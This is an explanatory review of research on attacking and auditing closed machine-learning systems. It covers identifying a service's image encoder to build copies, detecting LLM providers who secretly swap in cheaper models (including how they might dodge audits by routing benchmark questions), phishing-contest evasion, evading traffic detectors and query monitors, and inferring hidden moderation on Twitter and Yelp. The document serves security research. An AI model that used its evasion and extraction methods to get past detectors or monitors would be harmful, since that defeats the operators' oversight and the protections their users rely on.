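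For each encoder on a list of candidates, they made images that look nothing like a chosen photograph but have nearly the same embedding under that encoder. A service built on it should then give both images the same answer. Under other encoders the embeddings differ, so the answers should match less often. With ten photographs and five made-up images for each, a candidate's score ζᵢ is the share of the 50 pairs that get matching answers. Fu and colleagues then compute

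zᵢ = (ζᵢ − mean of all scores) / standard deviation of all scores,

and name a candidate if it is the only one with z above 1.7.

Researchers built 18 image classification services from six encoders and three datasets. Their method identified the encoder in 16 of them and returned no encoder for the other two. The strength of the evidence varied a lot among the 16 successes. In one service, 52% of the pairs matched for the right encoder and at most 2% for any other. In another, only one pair out of 50 matched for the right encoder and none matched for the others. Both services had the same z-score, 2.04.

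With six candidates, z can't exceed 5/√6 ≈ 2.04, and it reaches that value whenever five candidates tie and the sixth does better, however slightly. A single match is some evidence, since 28 of the 30 wrong candidates on that dataset had no matches. But it gets the same z-score as 26 matches would when the other five candidates have none.

The method also works only if the right encoder is on the list. Fu and colleagues claim in their introduction that it never selects a wrong one, even when the right one is missing, but when they tested this on six services, it did so once.

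Making the images takes a million queries for each candidate, at an estimated cost of up to $100. Those queries go to the encoder's supplier. The service under investigation receives only about 300 images, so its operator would probably not notice the test by watching for unusual numbers of queries.

Knowing which encoder a service uses can greatly improve a stand-in model. Fu and colleagues built several services on the same encoder, then tried to copy each one using 50,000 labels from it. The table shows how often the copies of two of these services, one for each dataset, agreed with the originals.

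| How they built the copy | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| With the right encoder | 92.8% | 28.5% |
| With a wrong encoder | 69.1% | 7.0% |
| Without a ready-made encoder | 15.8% | 11.9% |

Using the right encoder improved the copies on both datasets, but the copy for house numbers was still poor. The researchers had also built these services to a simple design, and a commercial service might use several encoders or retrain the one it started with. But Fu and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a published model that answers questions about images, and identified its encoder from a list of seven.

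### Whether a service runs the model it names

A language-model provider could advertise one model but run a cheaper one, or a compressed version of the same one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how customers could detect this, including by asking the model what it is, running benchmarks and comparing the probabilities it assigns to words. It also considers how a dishonest provider might evade detection, for example by recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the advertised model, or by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time.

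*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The auditor generates many answers to the prompt with a genuine copy of the model, gives every answer a numerical score, and finds where the service's answer falls among them. If m is the number of genuine answers, the relative rank is

u = (number of genuine answers with a lower score) / m.

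If the service runs the same model with the same settings, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A cluster of high or low values over many prompts suggests that the model or its settings differ. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the audit.

Any such test needs more queries when the provider substitutes only some of its answers. If the provider sends a fraction q of requests to another model, the difference in the distribution of answers shrinks to q times its full size. The number of queries needed to detect a small difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so if the provider substitutes a tenth of its answers, an auditor needs about 100 times as many queries as if it substituted all of them.

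The rank test also requires a genuine copy of the model, which an outsider can get only if the developer has released the weights. For a fully closed model, an outsider can compare today's answers with last month's. That may show that the service has changed, but not whether it ran the advertised model at either time.

Detecting when a provider has substituted one hosted model for another remained an open problem in October 2026. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues that audits based only on a model's outputs or style often fail to detect realistic substitutions, and that many alternatives need access that customers don't have. It proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material and checks the summaries of the model's reasoning that users can see.

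An unannounced change to a closed service can spoil an experiment even if the provider isn't being dishonest. If one team reports that an attack on a closed service works 60% of the time and another team later gets 20%, the first team may have made a mistake, or the provider may have replaced the model, altered a filter or fixed the weakness. Pajola and Conti told all four companies about the weakness they found, so a failure to reproduce their results today would not be evidence against them.

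A service may also be updated during a single study. A researcher who tests one attack in March and another in April may then mistake the effect of an update for a difference between the attacks. Alternating the two attacks reduces this risk. Sending the same ordinary inputs at regular intervals can reveal some updates, but it will miss any that affect only the inputs used in the attack. A dated record of every input and answer, with any version number, shows how the service behaved even if that version is no longer available.

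### Four perfect scores in a phishing contest

The number of queries can be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes, though researchers often use it. A 2021 contest shows the problem. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven closed detectors would miss them. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Each evasion earned one point, for a maximum score of 70, and the number of queries decided ties.

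Four teams scored 70. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records from the organisers.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | 2 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Not reported |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | 1 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Not reported |

By queries, the winners were 47% cheaper than the team in third place. By time, they look much more expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues compare two people working for 42 days with one person working for 12, and call this an eightfold increase "in absolute time". Their own figures give

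(2 × 42) / (1 × 12) = 7

in person-days, and only 3.5 in elapsed time.

Even the ratio of seven assumes that both teams started on the first day and worked until their last submission. The organisers recorded submissions but not individual queries, so there is no record of what a team did before its first submission. Counting only the days between first and last submissions gives 22 person-days for the winners and seven for the third-placed contestant, a ratio of about three. Neither calculation measures how many hours anyone worked. Apruzzese and colleagues also credit the second-placed team with at least 19 days, although its submissions span only ten.

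The public leaderboard complicates the comparison further. From day 12, everyone could see that a perfect score was possible with 608 queries and that a winner would have to use fewer. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, said they had considered building a model to copy the detectors' behaviour, which takes many queries. They said they dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the 343-query result appeared on day 41, ten days after the winners' first submission. Seven hours after it appeared, the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector.

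The low query counts therefore partly reflect the contest's rules. Judging by its number of queries, the fourth-placed team probably automated its attack and may have spent the least effort of all. At the price Gao and colleagues paid for Tencent's image service, the team's extra 9,662 queries would have cost about $3.80, far less than a day of a security expert's time. The contest set no limit on queries, but a real phisher would have more reason to save them if the detector's operator blocked anyone who sent thousands of similar pages.

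## Studying invisible systems through logs and indirect signs

Most methods for testing closed systems depend on comparing answers, such as the scores of a sentence with and without hidden characters. Contestants in the phishing contest received a probability for every page they sent, but real phishers usually get no such number, and neither do spammers whose posts seem to go unread. When a system shows its users no answer, researchers have to infer its decisions from their consequences or get records from whoever runs it.

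### The explicit feedback assumption

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises attack studies for assuming that an attacker gets a clear response to every query. It accepts this "explicit feedback assumption" for services that exist to give answers. A malware scanner for uploaded files has to return a verdict, so an attacker can use it like any other customer. A hospital system that detects improper access to patient records reports to the hospital's own staff, not to customers, and a nurse who opens the wrong record may hear nothing about it for weeks.

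Systems sometimes leak outputs that are meant to be hidden. Researchers at Silent Break Security discovered that Proofpoint, an email security company, was writing its spam model's outputs into the headers of the emails it scanned, though it had no need to show them to senders. The researchers sent many emails, collected the outputs and used them to train a copy of the model. With the copy, they designed emails that evaded the original.

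Without a leak, assumptions about what an attacker knows can be hard to believe. Eykholt and colleagues examine *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023), in which a doctor or nurse disguises an improper look at one record by opening others. This attacker knows the detector completely. With the whole access log, the attacker hid 77% of the improper requests and 100% of the covering requests. With only part of the log, those figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% of an average week's log is 24,749 requests, while a physician sees about 20 patients a day, or 140 in a week without a day off. The attacker might also know of some colleagues' requests, but would still have to guess thousands correctly.

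Another problem is that most experiments count a query the detector flags the same as one it passes. On a real network, a flagged query may lead to a rate limit, a block or a review by a security analyst. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr designed attacks to draw as few flags as possible, but these still drew a few hundred, which Eykholt and colleagues consider plenty to alert a defender.

They also measured how easily the usual trial and error can be detected. One attack that uses an image classifier's scores needed an average of 63 to 72 queries to fool it. Simple monitors that compared each new query with the previous 50 caught 66% to 92% of these attacks, depending on the monitor and the classifier. In one test, inserting 35 rounds of unrelated images between suspicious queries raised the attack's success rate from 13% to 23%. These attackers received an answer to each query. An attacker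 who had to repeat a query several times to infer one answer would be easier to detect.

### Reading a verdict from network traffic

Missing replies can reveal what a network's traffic detector blocks. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that a detector sits at the entrance to the victim's network and drops traffic it classifies as malicious. The attacker sends harmless traffic with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack, and counts it as passed if a machine behind the detector replies within a set time and as blocked otherwise.

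The attack by Liu and colleagues uses public recordings to learn what ordinary traffic looks like, then uses the pass-or-fail signs to choose which packets to change. They tested it with 12 kinds of malicious traffic against six detectors from the research literature. It succeeded 96.65% of the time on average, and the lowest rate for any combination of traffic and detector was about 75%. The abstract, however, presents the 96.65% average as a minimum.

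These results depend on what the operator does with suspicious traffic.

| What the operator does | What the sender observes |
|---|---|
| Drops the suspicious traffic at once | No reply, and the sender can try again |
| Slows it down | A delay, which a busy network can also cause |
| Lets it through and alerts the staff | A normal reply, which looks like a pass |
| Blocks the sender's address | No reply to anything, including harmless traffic |

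Liu and colleagues defend the case in the top row. Many legitimate users can share one internet address, so blocking the whole address may do more damage than dropping a few packets, and they report that open-source detectors drop packets by default. The assumption is therefore reasonable for automatic filters at the edge of a network. It fails for a detector that only raises alerts, because an attacker would think the detector had missed everything.

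Timing can mislead the attacker as well. Some detectors need much of a connection's traffic before they can classify it, and by then the victim's machine may have replied to the opening packet. The attacker would then record the connection as having passed before the detector had classified it.

Liu and colleagues did test unreliable feedback. When 5% of the signs were wrong, the success rate fell by about six percentage points on average, and at 30% it declined further without collapsing. An attacker can average out random errors with more probes. If a fraction r of the signs is wrong at random, the difference between two versions of the traffic shrinks to (1 − 2r) times its true size, and the number of probes needed to detect it grows roughly as

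1 / (1 − 2r)².

The attacker needs about 1.2 times as many probes at r = 0.05 and about six times as many at r = 0.30. More probes don't help against a detector that lets everything through and alerts the staff, because the wrong signs all err in the same direction.

Against one detector, the attack reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that so few probes would not set off the alarms in common security products. But none of their six targets was a deployed product with staff watching it, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the probes.

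*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, from December 2025, also considers attackers who use weaker signs, such as the system's response time. The attacker alters the traffic gradually and looks for a sudden change in the delays, which might mean that the detector has begun to treat the traffic differently. This works only if the detector's decision affects the delay. If the detector examines a copy of the traffic, its processing time doesn't slow the original.

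The paper's main proposal is to make such signs less reliable. Its defence monitors the system's response times and processor use. When these change abruptly, it identifies the traffic features that have moved furthest from their normal values and adds random noise to them before the detector classifies the traffic. For a feature xᵢ, the altered value is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + a random number between −εᵢ and εᵢ, where εᵢ = ε₀ + αδᵢ.

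Here δᵢ measures how unusual the feature has become, ε₀ is the small amount of noise added to every feature, and α sets how strongly the defence reacts. An attacker who repeats a probe may then get a different result and draw the wrong conclusion about which feature mattered. The noise goes into the detector's own input, so it could also make the detector miss an attack. The paper reports that accuracy did not fall, but anyone adopting the defence would want to check this on their own traffic.

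### Attacks that need no feedback

An attacker can also prepare an attack in advance and never check the system's output. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020) studies systems that draw conclusions from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. An internet provider might use one to work out which websites someone visits through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The "attacker" trying to fool the system could be a Tor volunteer protecting those users.

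The volunteer has to alter packets as they pass, without knowing which packets will follow. An ordinary adversarial example won't do, because it requires the complete input. Nasr and colleagues instead looked for one pattern of changes, δ, that works on whatever traffic comes along, so that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

for as many inputs x as possible. The pattern can consist of delays, larger packets or dummy packets, and a further step keeps the result valid as network traffic. Adding 10% to the volume of data reduced the accuracy of leading website-identification methods by 90%. In another test, the system tried to match traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it. Small random-looking delays, with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, reduced the share of true matches it found from 90% to 20%.

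Apruzzese and colleagues praise this as an exemplary attack on an invisible system. The volunteer doesn't need a verdict from the provider, but does need a lot of other knowledge. Nasr and colleagues computed the changes using the target model, then reported that the same changes also worked on models with other architectures. In both cases the attacker had sample traffic similar to the target's training data. This is easy to get for website identification, because anyone can visit the websites and record the traffic, but a spammer has no comparable way to collect Facebook's training data.

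Nasr and colleagues could count successes because they ran the classifiers themselves. A real volunteer would never find out whether the changes had fooled the provider, or whether they had stopped working after the provider retrained its model.

Knowing nothing about a system appears to be a much greater handicap. Apruzzese and colleagues describe tests by Barradas and colleagues in which attackers who were unaware of a system called FlowLens failed to evade it. Liu and colleagues, using pass-or-fail feedback, evaded a detector based on FlowLens 97% of the time. The attackers in the two studies also had different tasks and methods, so the difference can't be attributed to feedback alone.

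### What a post without readers reveals

Social networks give much weaker signs than a missing network reply. Suppose that a platform has hidden 10% of accounts, so that nobody sees their posts, and that an ordinary account's post reaches nobody 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. Somebody publishes one post and nobody views it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the platform has hidden the account is

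0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.10 / 0.37 ≈ 27%.

The author has learned something, but the likeliest explanation is still bad luck. After five such posts in a row, the probability is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30⁵) ≈ 98%.

Five posts seem to settle the matter, but only because the calculation treats them as independent. Suppose instead that a quarter of ordinary accounts have no active followers and never reach anybody, while each post from the others fails one time in 15. An ordinary post still reaches nobody 30% of the time on average, since

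0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (1/15) = 0.30.

A single failure therefore still gives 27%. But an account with no active followers will fail five times out of five, just like a hidden one, so five failures raise the probability only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 31%.

Even a thousand failures would leave it at 31%. The author would have to find out whether the account had any active followers, and can't learn that from another post.

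Partial hiding causes a different problem. If a demoted account's posts reach nobody 60% of the time instead of always, five unseen posts in a row raise the probability that the account is demoted to 78%, under the independence assumption. However, fewer than 8% of demoted accounts would have such a run. Most owners of demoted accounts would get an occasional view and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

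Even if the author becomes 98% sure that the account is hidden, they still can't tell which part of the system is responsible. Suppose the platform hid half of the hidden accounts because they looked fake, 30% because they posted too fast and 20% because of their content. Each reason produces the same silence, so the evidence can't favour one over another. After five failures the probabilities are about 49%, 29% and 20%, in the same proportions as before the author posted anything.

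To separate these explanations, the author would have to change one thing at a time, for example by posting the same picture from another account. If that post reaches readers, the old account was probably at fault, but the second post may just have had better luck, so each comparison takes several posts. Sitawarin and colleagues allowed 5,000 yes-or-no answers for each image. An attack that needed that many would require 25,000 posts if every answer took five.

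All this posting may also create the problem it is meant to detect. If each test post has a 5% chance of getting an ordinary account hidden, five posts will hide

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of the ordinary accounts that try the test. A spammer might then blame the picture in the first post, when the platform had really reacted to the next four. Facebook's response step can add to the confusion by waiting before it acts.

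### Yelp's public results and secret rules

Outside researchers do better when they can find a platform's decisions without relying on audience numbers. Yelp, a business review site, kept its filtering rules secret but published the filtered reviews on a separate list. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) used this list to study the rules in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*. They collected about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area and trained models to predict which reviews Yelp had filtered. Yelp had filtered about 14% of them.

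Earlier work suggested that fake reviews could be identified by their wording. Ott and colleagues had paid people a dollar each to invent 400 favourable hotel reviews, and a model could distinguish these from real ones with about 90% accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated that experiment, then tried the same approach on Yelp's filtering decisions. In every test in the table, half the reviews were fake or filtered, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

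| What the model learned from | What it had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of paid fakes | Paid fakes | 89% |
| Wording of Yelp reviews | Yelp's filtering | At most 68% |
| Reviewers' behaviour on Yelp | Yelp's filtering | 86% |
| Wording of paid fakes | Yelp's filtering | 53–55% |

The model in the bottom row did very well on the kind of artificial fake review it was trained on, but hardly better than chance at predicting what Yelp would filter. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about Yelp from an attack that defeated this model. Anyone who builds a stand-in model from artificial data risks the same problem.

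The behavioural model used five measures of each reviewer, including the largest number of reviews written in a day, the share of favourable ratings and how similar the person's reviews were to one another. Three quarters of the people with filtered reviews had written at least six reviews in one day, while 90% of those with no filtered reviews had never written more than three in a day.

Mukherjee and colleagues left out friend counts and votes from other users. Filtering a review makes it harder for its author to gain either, so those numbers could be a result of Yelp's decision instead of a reason for it. The same precaution is sensible in any attempt to explain a hidden system from its users' profiles.

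Based on these results, the researchers suggest that Yelp might be using behavioural clues. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because a model can predict a decision without using the same information as the system that made it. Removing any one of the five facts reduced their model's performance by only 2% to 6%, so the facts overlap considerably, and Yelp could be using some of them or something else correlated with them.

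Their further claim that Yelp filters reasonably well is weaker. They argue that the filter must be fairly accurate because people whose reviews it filters behave like spammers. But if Yelp filters people for unusual behaviour, those people will behave unusually whether or not their reviews are fake. An honest tourist filtered for reviewing six restaurants on the flight home would count as evidence that the filter works. Testing the filter's accuracy would require knowing which reviews were fake, and the study had only Yelp's decisions.

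Kamerer's *Understanding the Yelp review filter* examined reviews of restaurants and religious organisations and also found that the reviewer mattered more than the review, whose content did not predict filtering at all. However, the traits differed, since Yelp mostly filtered occasional, isolated reviewers. This can be consistent with the burst of six reviews in a day if many people write several at once and then leave the site. But isolation is similar to the traits that Mukherjee and colleagues excluded, because a person whose reviews nobody sees will struggle to make friends on Yelp.

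### Looking for shadow bans on Twitter

Twitter did not publish a list of the accounts it had demoted. Users accused it of shadow banning, which means reducing an account's visibility without telling its owner. In July 2018 the company denied the practice and attributed some of the problems to bugs. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) checked more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020 to see whether bugs were a plausible explanation.

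They looked for three effects that an outsider could observe directly:

- Twitter never suggested the account when somebody started typing its name,
- the account did not appear in search results, even under its exact name,
- other users saw a notice that a tweet was unavailable where the account's tweet should have been.

These tests avoid much of the uncertainty in counting views, because a missing search result for an exact name doesn't depend on whether any followers are online. Le Merrer and colleagues say the tests produce no false positives, since an account that fails one does have reduced visibility at that moment. The tests don't show why, and Twitter may also have used other kinds of demotion that outsiders had no practical way to detect.

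The researchers started from four groups of accounts and identified the people they had recently interacted with, then those people's contacts. The table shows how common the limits were and how often they affected the neighbours of limited and unlimited accounts.

| Starting group | Accounts with limits | Neighbours with limits, if the account has limits | Neighbours with limits, if it has none |
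|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 2.34% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Suspected bots | 1.97% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Famous accounts | 0.74% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| French members of parliament | 0.50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The percentages describe networks around the starting accounts, so the last row doesn't mean that Twitter had limited one in 200 members of parliament. The 2.34% figure also isn't an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because the researchers could sample only accounts created before late 2015 and had to discard the 93% of random starting accounts that had had no interactions since 2019.

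The 10% invented for the earlier example would be too high even if every limited account in the random group's networks were completely hidden. If we use 2.34% instead, one post without readers raises the probability that the account is hidden to about 7%, and five independent ones raise it to 91%.

The strongest evidence in the study is that limited accounts cluster together. In the networks around randomly chosen users, neighbours of limited accounts were eight times as likely to be limited as neighbours of other accounts. A bug that affected accounts at random would not produce this pattern, and the researchers' statistical tests indicated that such a bug was unlikely. A model in which limits spread between users like an infection fitted the data better.

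This counts against only one kind of bug. People who interact tend to share a language, an interest or an app, so a faulty rule that affected one of these would also produce clusters. So would a deliberate policy against spam, since spammers promote one another's posts. The infection model describes where the limits were, but it doesn't show that Twitter punished people for their contacts.

Nearly all the accounts with unavailable tweets were also missing from search and suggestions, but only 9% of the accounts missing from suggestions had unavailable tweets. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that this pattern would fit a system of escalating penalties. They checked the accounts at a single point in time, so they couldn't see whether the milder limits had come first.

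### A month in a phishing detector's logs

People who run an invisible system can see what outsiders have to infer, and they may also learn from its logs what real attackers do. Public records contain little about real attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of failures, and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". An attack that nobody notices won't be in such a database, so they turned to a security company's logs.

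The company's phishing detector combines several image classifiers, which check for things like familiar logos and login forms. It scores each page and passes the uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers limited their search to imitations of the 40 websites that phishers targeted most. The detector had marked 9,174 of these imitations as uncertain.

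Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had found 100 candidates, or roughly 2% of the pages they inspected. The rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new company logo that wasn't in its training data or the changing backgrounds on Netflix's pages.

They then identified the tricks the phishers had used on the 100 candidate pages. Some pages contained more than one trick, so the counts add up to 147.

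| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these techniques need no knowledge of machine learning. For decades, phishers have blurred and cropped images to get past software that reads text in them, and six of the pages had no logo or company name. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer low-effort methods that work, and probably did not use gradient calculations to make these pages.

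They acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of an existing adversarial attack, because a blurred logo looks much the same whether a phisher guessed that blurring would help or a program calculated it. Eykholt and colleagues therefore overstate the finding when they cite this study as showing that none of the phishers used such an attack.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers examined only pages that had made the detector uncertain. If a phishing page fooled the detector completely, the detector confidently marked it as harmless and no analyst saw it. An attacker who used gradients would aim for this result.

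Suppose phishers sent 1,000 pages with crude tricks and 200 with gradient-based changes. If the detector was uncertain about 10% of the crude pages and 1% of the gradient-based ones, the reviewers would find 100 crude pages and two gradient-based ones. Crude tricks would seem 50 times as common as gradient-based changes, when they were only five times as common. The bias could run the other way if crude pages fooled the detector more completely. Either way, pages selected because the detector was uncertain about them can't show how common each method was among all phishers.

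Visual inspection may have added to the bias, because a reviewer looking at a screenshot could easily mistake an imperceptibly altered page for an ordinary one. A random sample of the pages the detector had confidently passed, combined with later victim reports, would give a better idea of what got through.

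## What makes an attack study realistic

The phishers in the security company's logs seem to have relied mostly on blurred logos, cropped images and similar tricks. Critics who call academic attacks unrealistic by comparison can mean that no attacker could get the knowledge the attack requires, that no attacker could take the actions it requires, or that an attacker could do both but wouldn't find it worthwhile.

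An attack can be realistic in one sense and unrealistic in another. A doctor who wants to hide an improper look at a patient's record could easily open other records as cover, but could hardly know the hospital's entire access log. A spammer may know exactly how a 500-query attack works but be unable to run it on a site that never responds. A phisher with a copy of a detector could compute a gradient-based alteration, but has little reason to if blurring the logo works.

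### What organisations let outsiders do

Early studies of industry were mostly about attitudes. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and only two organisations named adversarial examples as the attack that would affect them most. One security analyst said that adversarial ML "looks futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware.

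In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked about access instead. They surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, recruiting them between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half had models in production. The table shows what the participants' organisations allowed third parties to do.

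| Access for third parties | Participants |
|---|---|
| Send inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| No access to inputs, outputs, weights or training data | 25.1% |
| Send inputs but see no outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Did not answer all four questions | 25.1% |

The third row is closest to the position of a spammer facing an invisible system, and it accounts for about a tenth of those who answered all four questions. A white-box evasion attack requires that outsiders can both send inputs and obtain the model, and only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders could do both. 34.6% reported that outsiders could send inputs, whether or not they could also obtain the model.

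Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that organisations allow with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | n/a |
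| No answer | 19.1% | n/a |

They conclude that research concentrates on a range that companies seldom allow. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. It would stay within the limits of the 24.1% of participants who allow more than 1,000 queries, over half of the 44.4% who allow any. Reducing the attack to a handful of queries could bring it within the limits of most of the others who allow queries.

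Research on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, makes stronger assumptions. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data, and in the other three, the attacker can alter more. Yet 71.6% of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data. An attacker might still plant material on public websites and wait for a company to collect it. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources.

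The survey probably understates the access a determined attacker can get, because it grouped clients with employees as insiders, and an attacker can become a client by buying a subscription. Its margin of error of about six percentage points is also too small, because it assumes a random sample and the participants were volunteers. It gives each participant equal weight, whether they work on a prototype or on a filter with a billion users.

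Some of the survey questions most relevant to unknown systems produced no usable answers. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how secret the input encoding was and how easily the organisation could detect an attack. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested they held little information. The researchers also dropped a planned question about whether systems return confidence scores. The survey therefore shows how often outsiders see an output, but not what the output contains.

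Participants' knowledge of AI security was not detectably related to how much access their organisations gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more. If so, a model may be inaccessible only because nobody has wanted to sell access to it yet, and it would lose that protection if somebody did.

Practitioners also dismiss attacks for reasons unrelated to access. The slides for the conference talk *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024) list the reasons that people in an earlier survey gave for considering evasion irrelevant. Besides access controls, they included how the organisation used ML and doubts about the attacker.

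### The case for assuming that the attacker knows everything

Many researchers deliberately give the attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise anyone who proposes a defence to assume the attacker knows how it works. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

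Their main argument is that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, while the reverse doesn't follow. They also point out how little random testing reveals. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

chance of finding a failure. An attacker who knows the system can search for that input directly.

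Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of a system can also be realistic. Gmail used a model that anyone could download. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which mostly argues against this view, describes a facial recognition service that exposed its code and training data through a misconfigured web service. It also describes Cylance, an antivirus product that people could take apart because the company distributed it to customers. They found a list the product used to recognise harmless files, and text from that list made malicious files look harmless.

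Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets, but a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and attackers should not be able to extract it by sending queries. The settings used for ordinary image resizing fail the second condition, since Sitawarin and colleagues could identify a common one in about 50 queries. Gmail's secret key does much better on that condition because nobody could guess it by trial and error. But replacing the key would presumably mean training a new model to read files scrambled with the new one, so it is harder to change than a password.

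*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, under which the attacker should at least know the model architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. Many real attackers have less access than this, since over a third of the participants in the survey allowed no queries. The paper also argues that a defence is no more robust if it only increases the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten. That is correct about the model, but a defence that turned ten minutes of work into ten weeks could be very valuable to a company, even if every attack still eventually succeeded.

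### The case for studying attackers who know less

Apruzzese and colleagues think it is unfair to reject a paper on a defence just because the assumed attacker has limited knowledge, if its authors can show that such attackers are likely. One of their reviewers thought it reasonable to test a defence against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to propose one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this point and agreed that defences against attackers with full knowledge would be better.

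The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They also say that evaluating a spam detector whose attacker has no direct access to the model should be very different from testing a self-driving car against the worst case. An attacker without the spam detector's weights can still know that there is a defence, adapt to it and try hard to get past it.

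Researchers still don't know how much a system is protected by attackers' ignorance of it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, who found a much smaller gap between informed and uninformed attacks than earlier estimates had. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* cites an experiment in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded with imperfect knowledge, compared with 100% with full knowledge. The Gmail study found both a large gap and a small one. Attacks built on a single stand-in model transferred poorly, but attacks built on a large collection of them did nearly as well as attacks built on the real model. An attacker's budget may therefore matter as much as what the attacker knows at the start.

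### An argument between Sophos and Battista Biggio

In a Twitter exchange in July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the security company Sophos AI, explained why adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. He posted a picture contrasting the simple malware detector in research papers with the complicated pipeline of a real one. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce the exchange.

Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher on adversarial ML, largely agreed, but argued that automated searches for useful changes to a program could still reveal blind spots in complex systems. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why the company should prioritize these attacks when more common ones already got past its detectors. Biggio replied that studying these attacks makes attacks harder and shows that models don't learn what people expect them to.

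Berlin then said that computing an adversarial example is easy, and that the hard part is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks "at scale", Sophos would block them within hours and force the attackers to rewrite their tool. Biggio answered that his group had never claimed to beat a complete antivirus product. They had wanted to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others.

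Berlin's bet is plausible for criminals who send out thousands of similar files, because Sophos can compare the files and find what they share. It is much less plausible for a spy who sends one file to one person. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly note that academics tend to imagine subtle attackers, while companies prioritize defending against bulk attacks. Nobody tested the bet, and Berlin had an obvious interest in his company's reputation.

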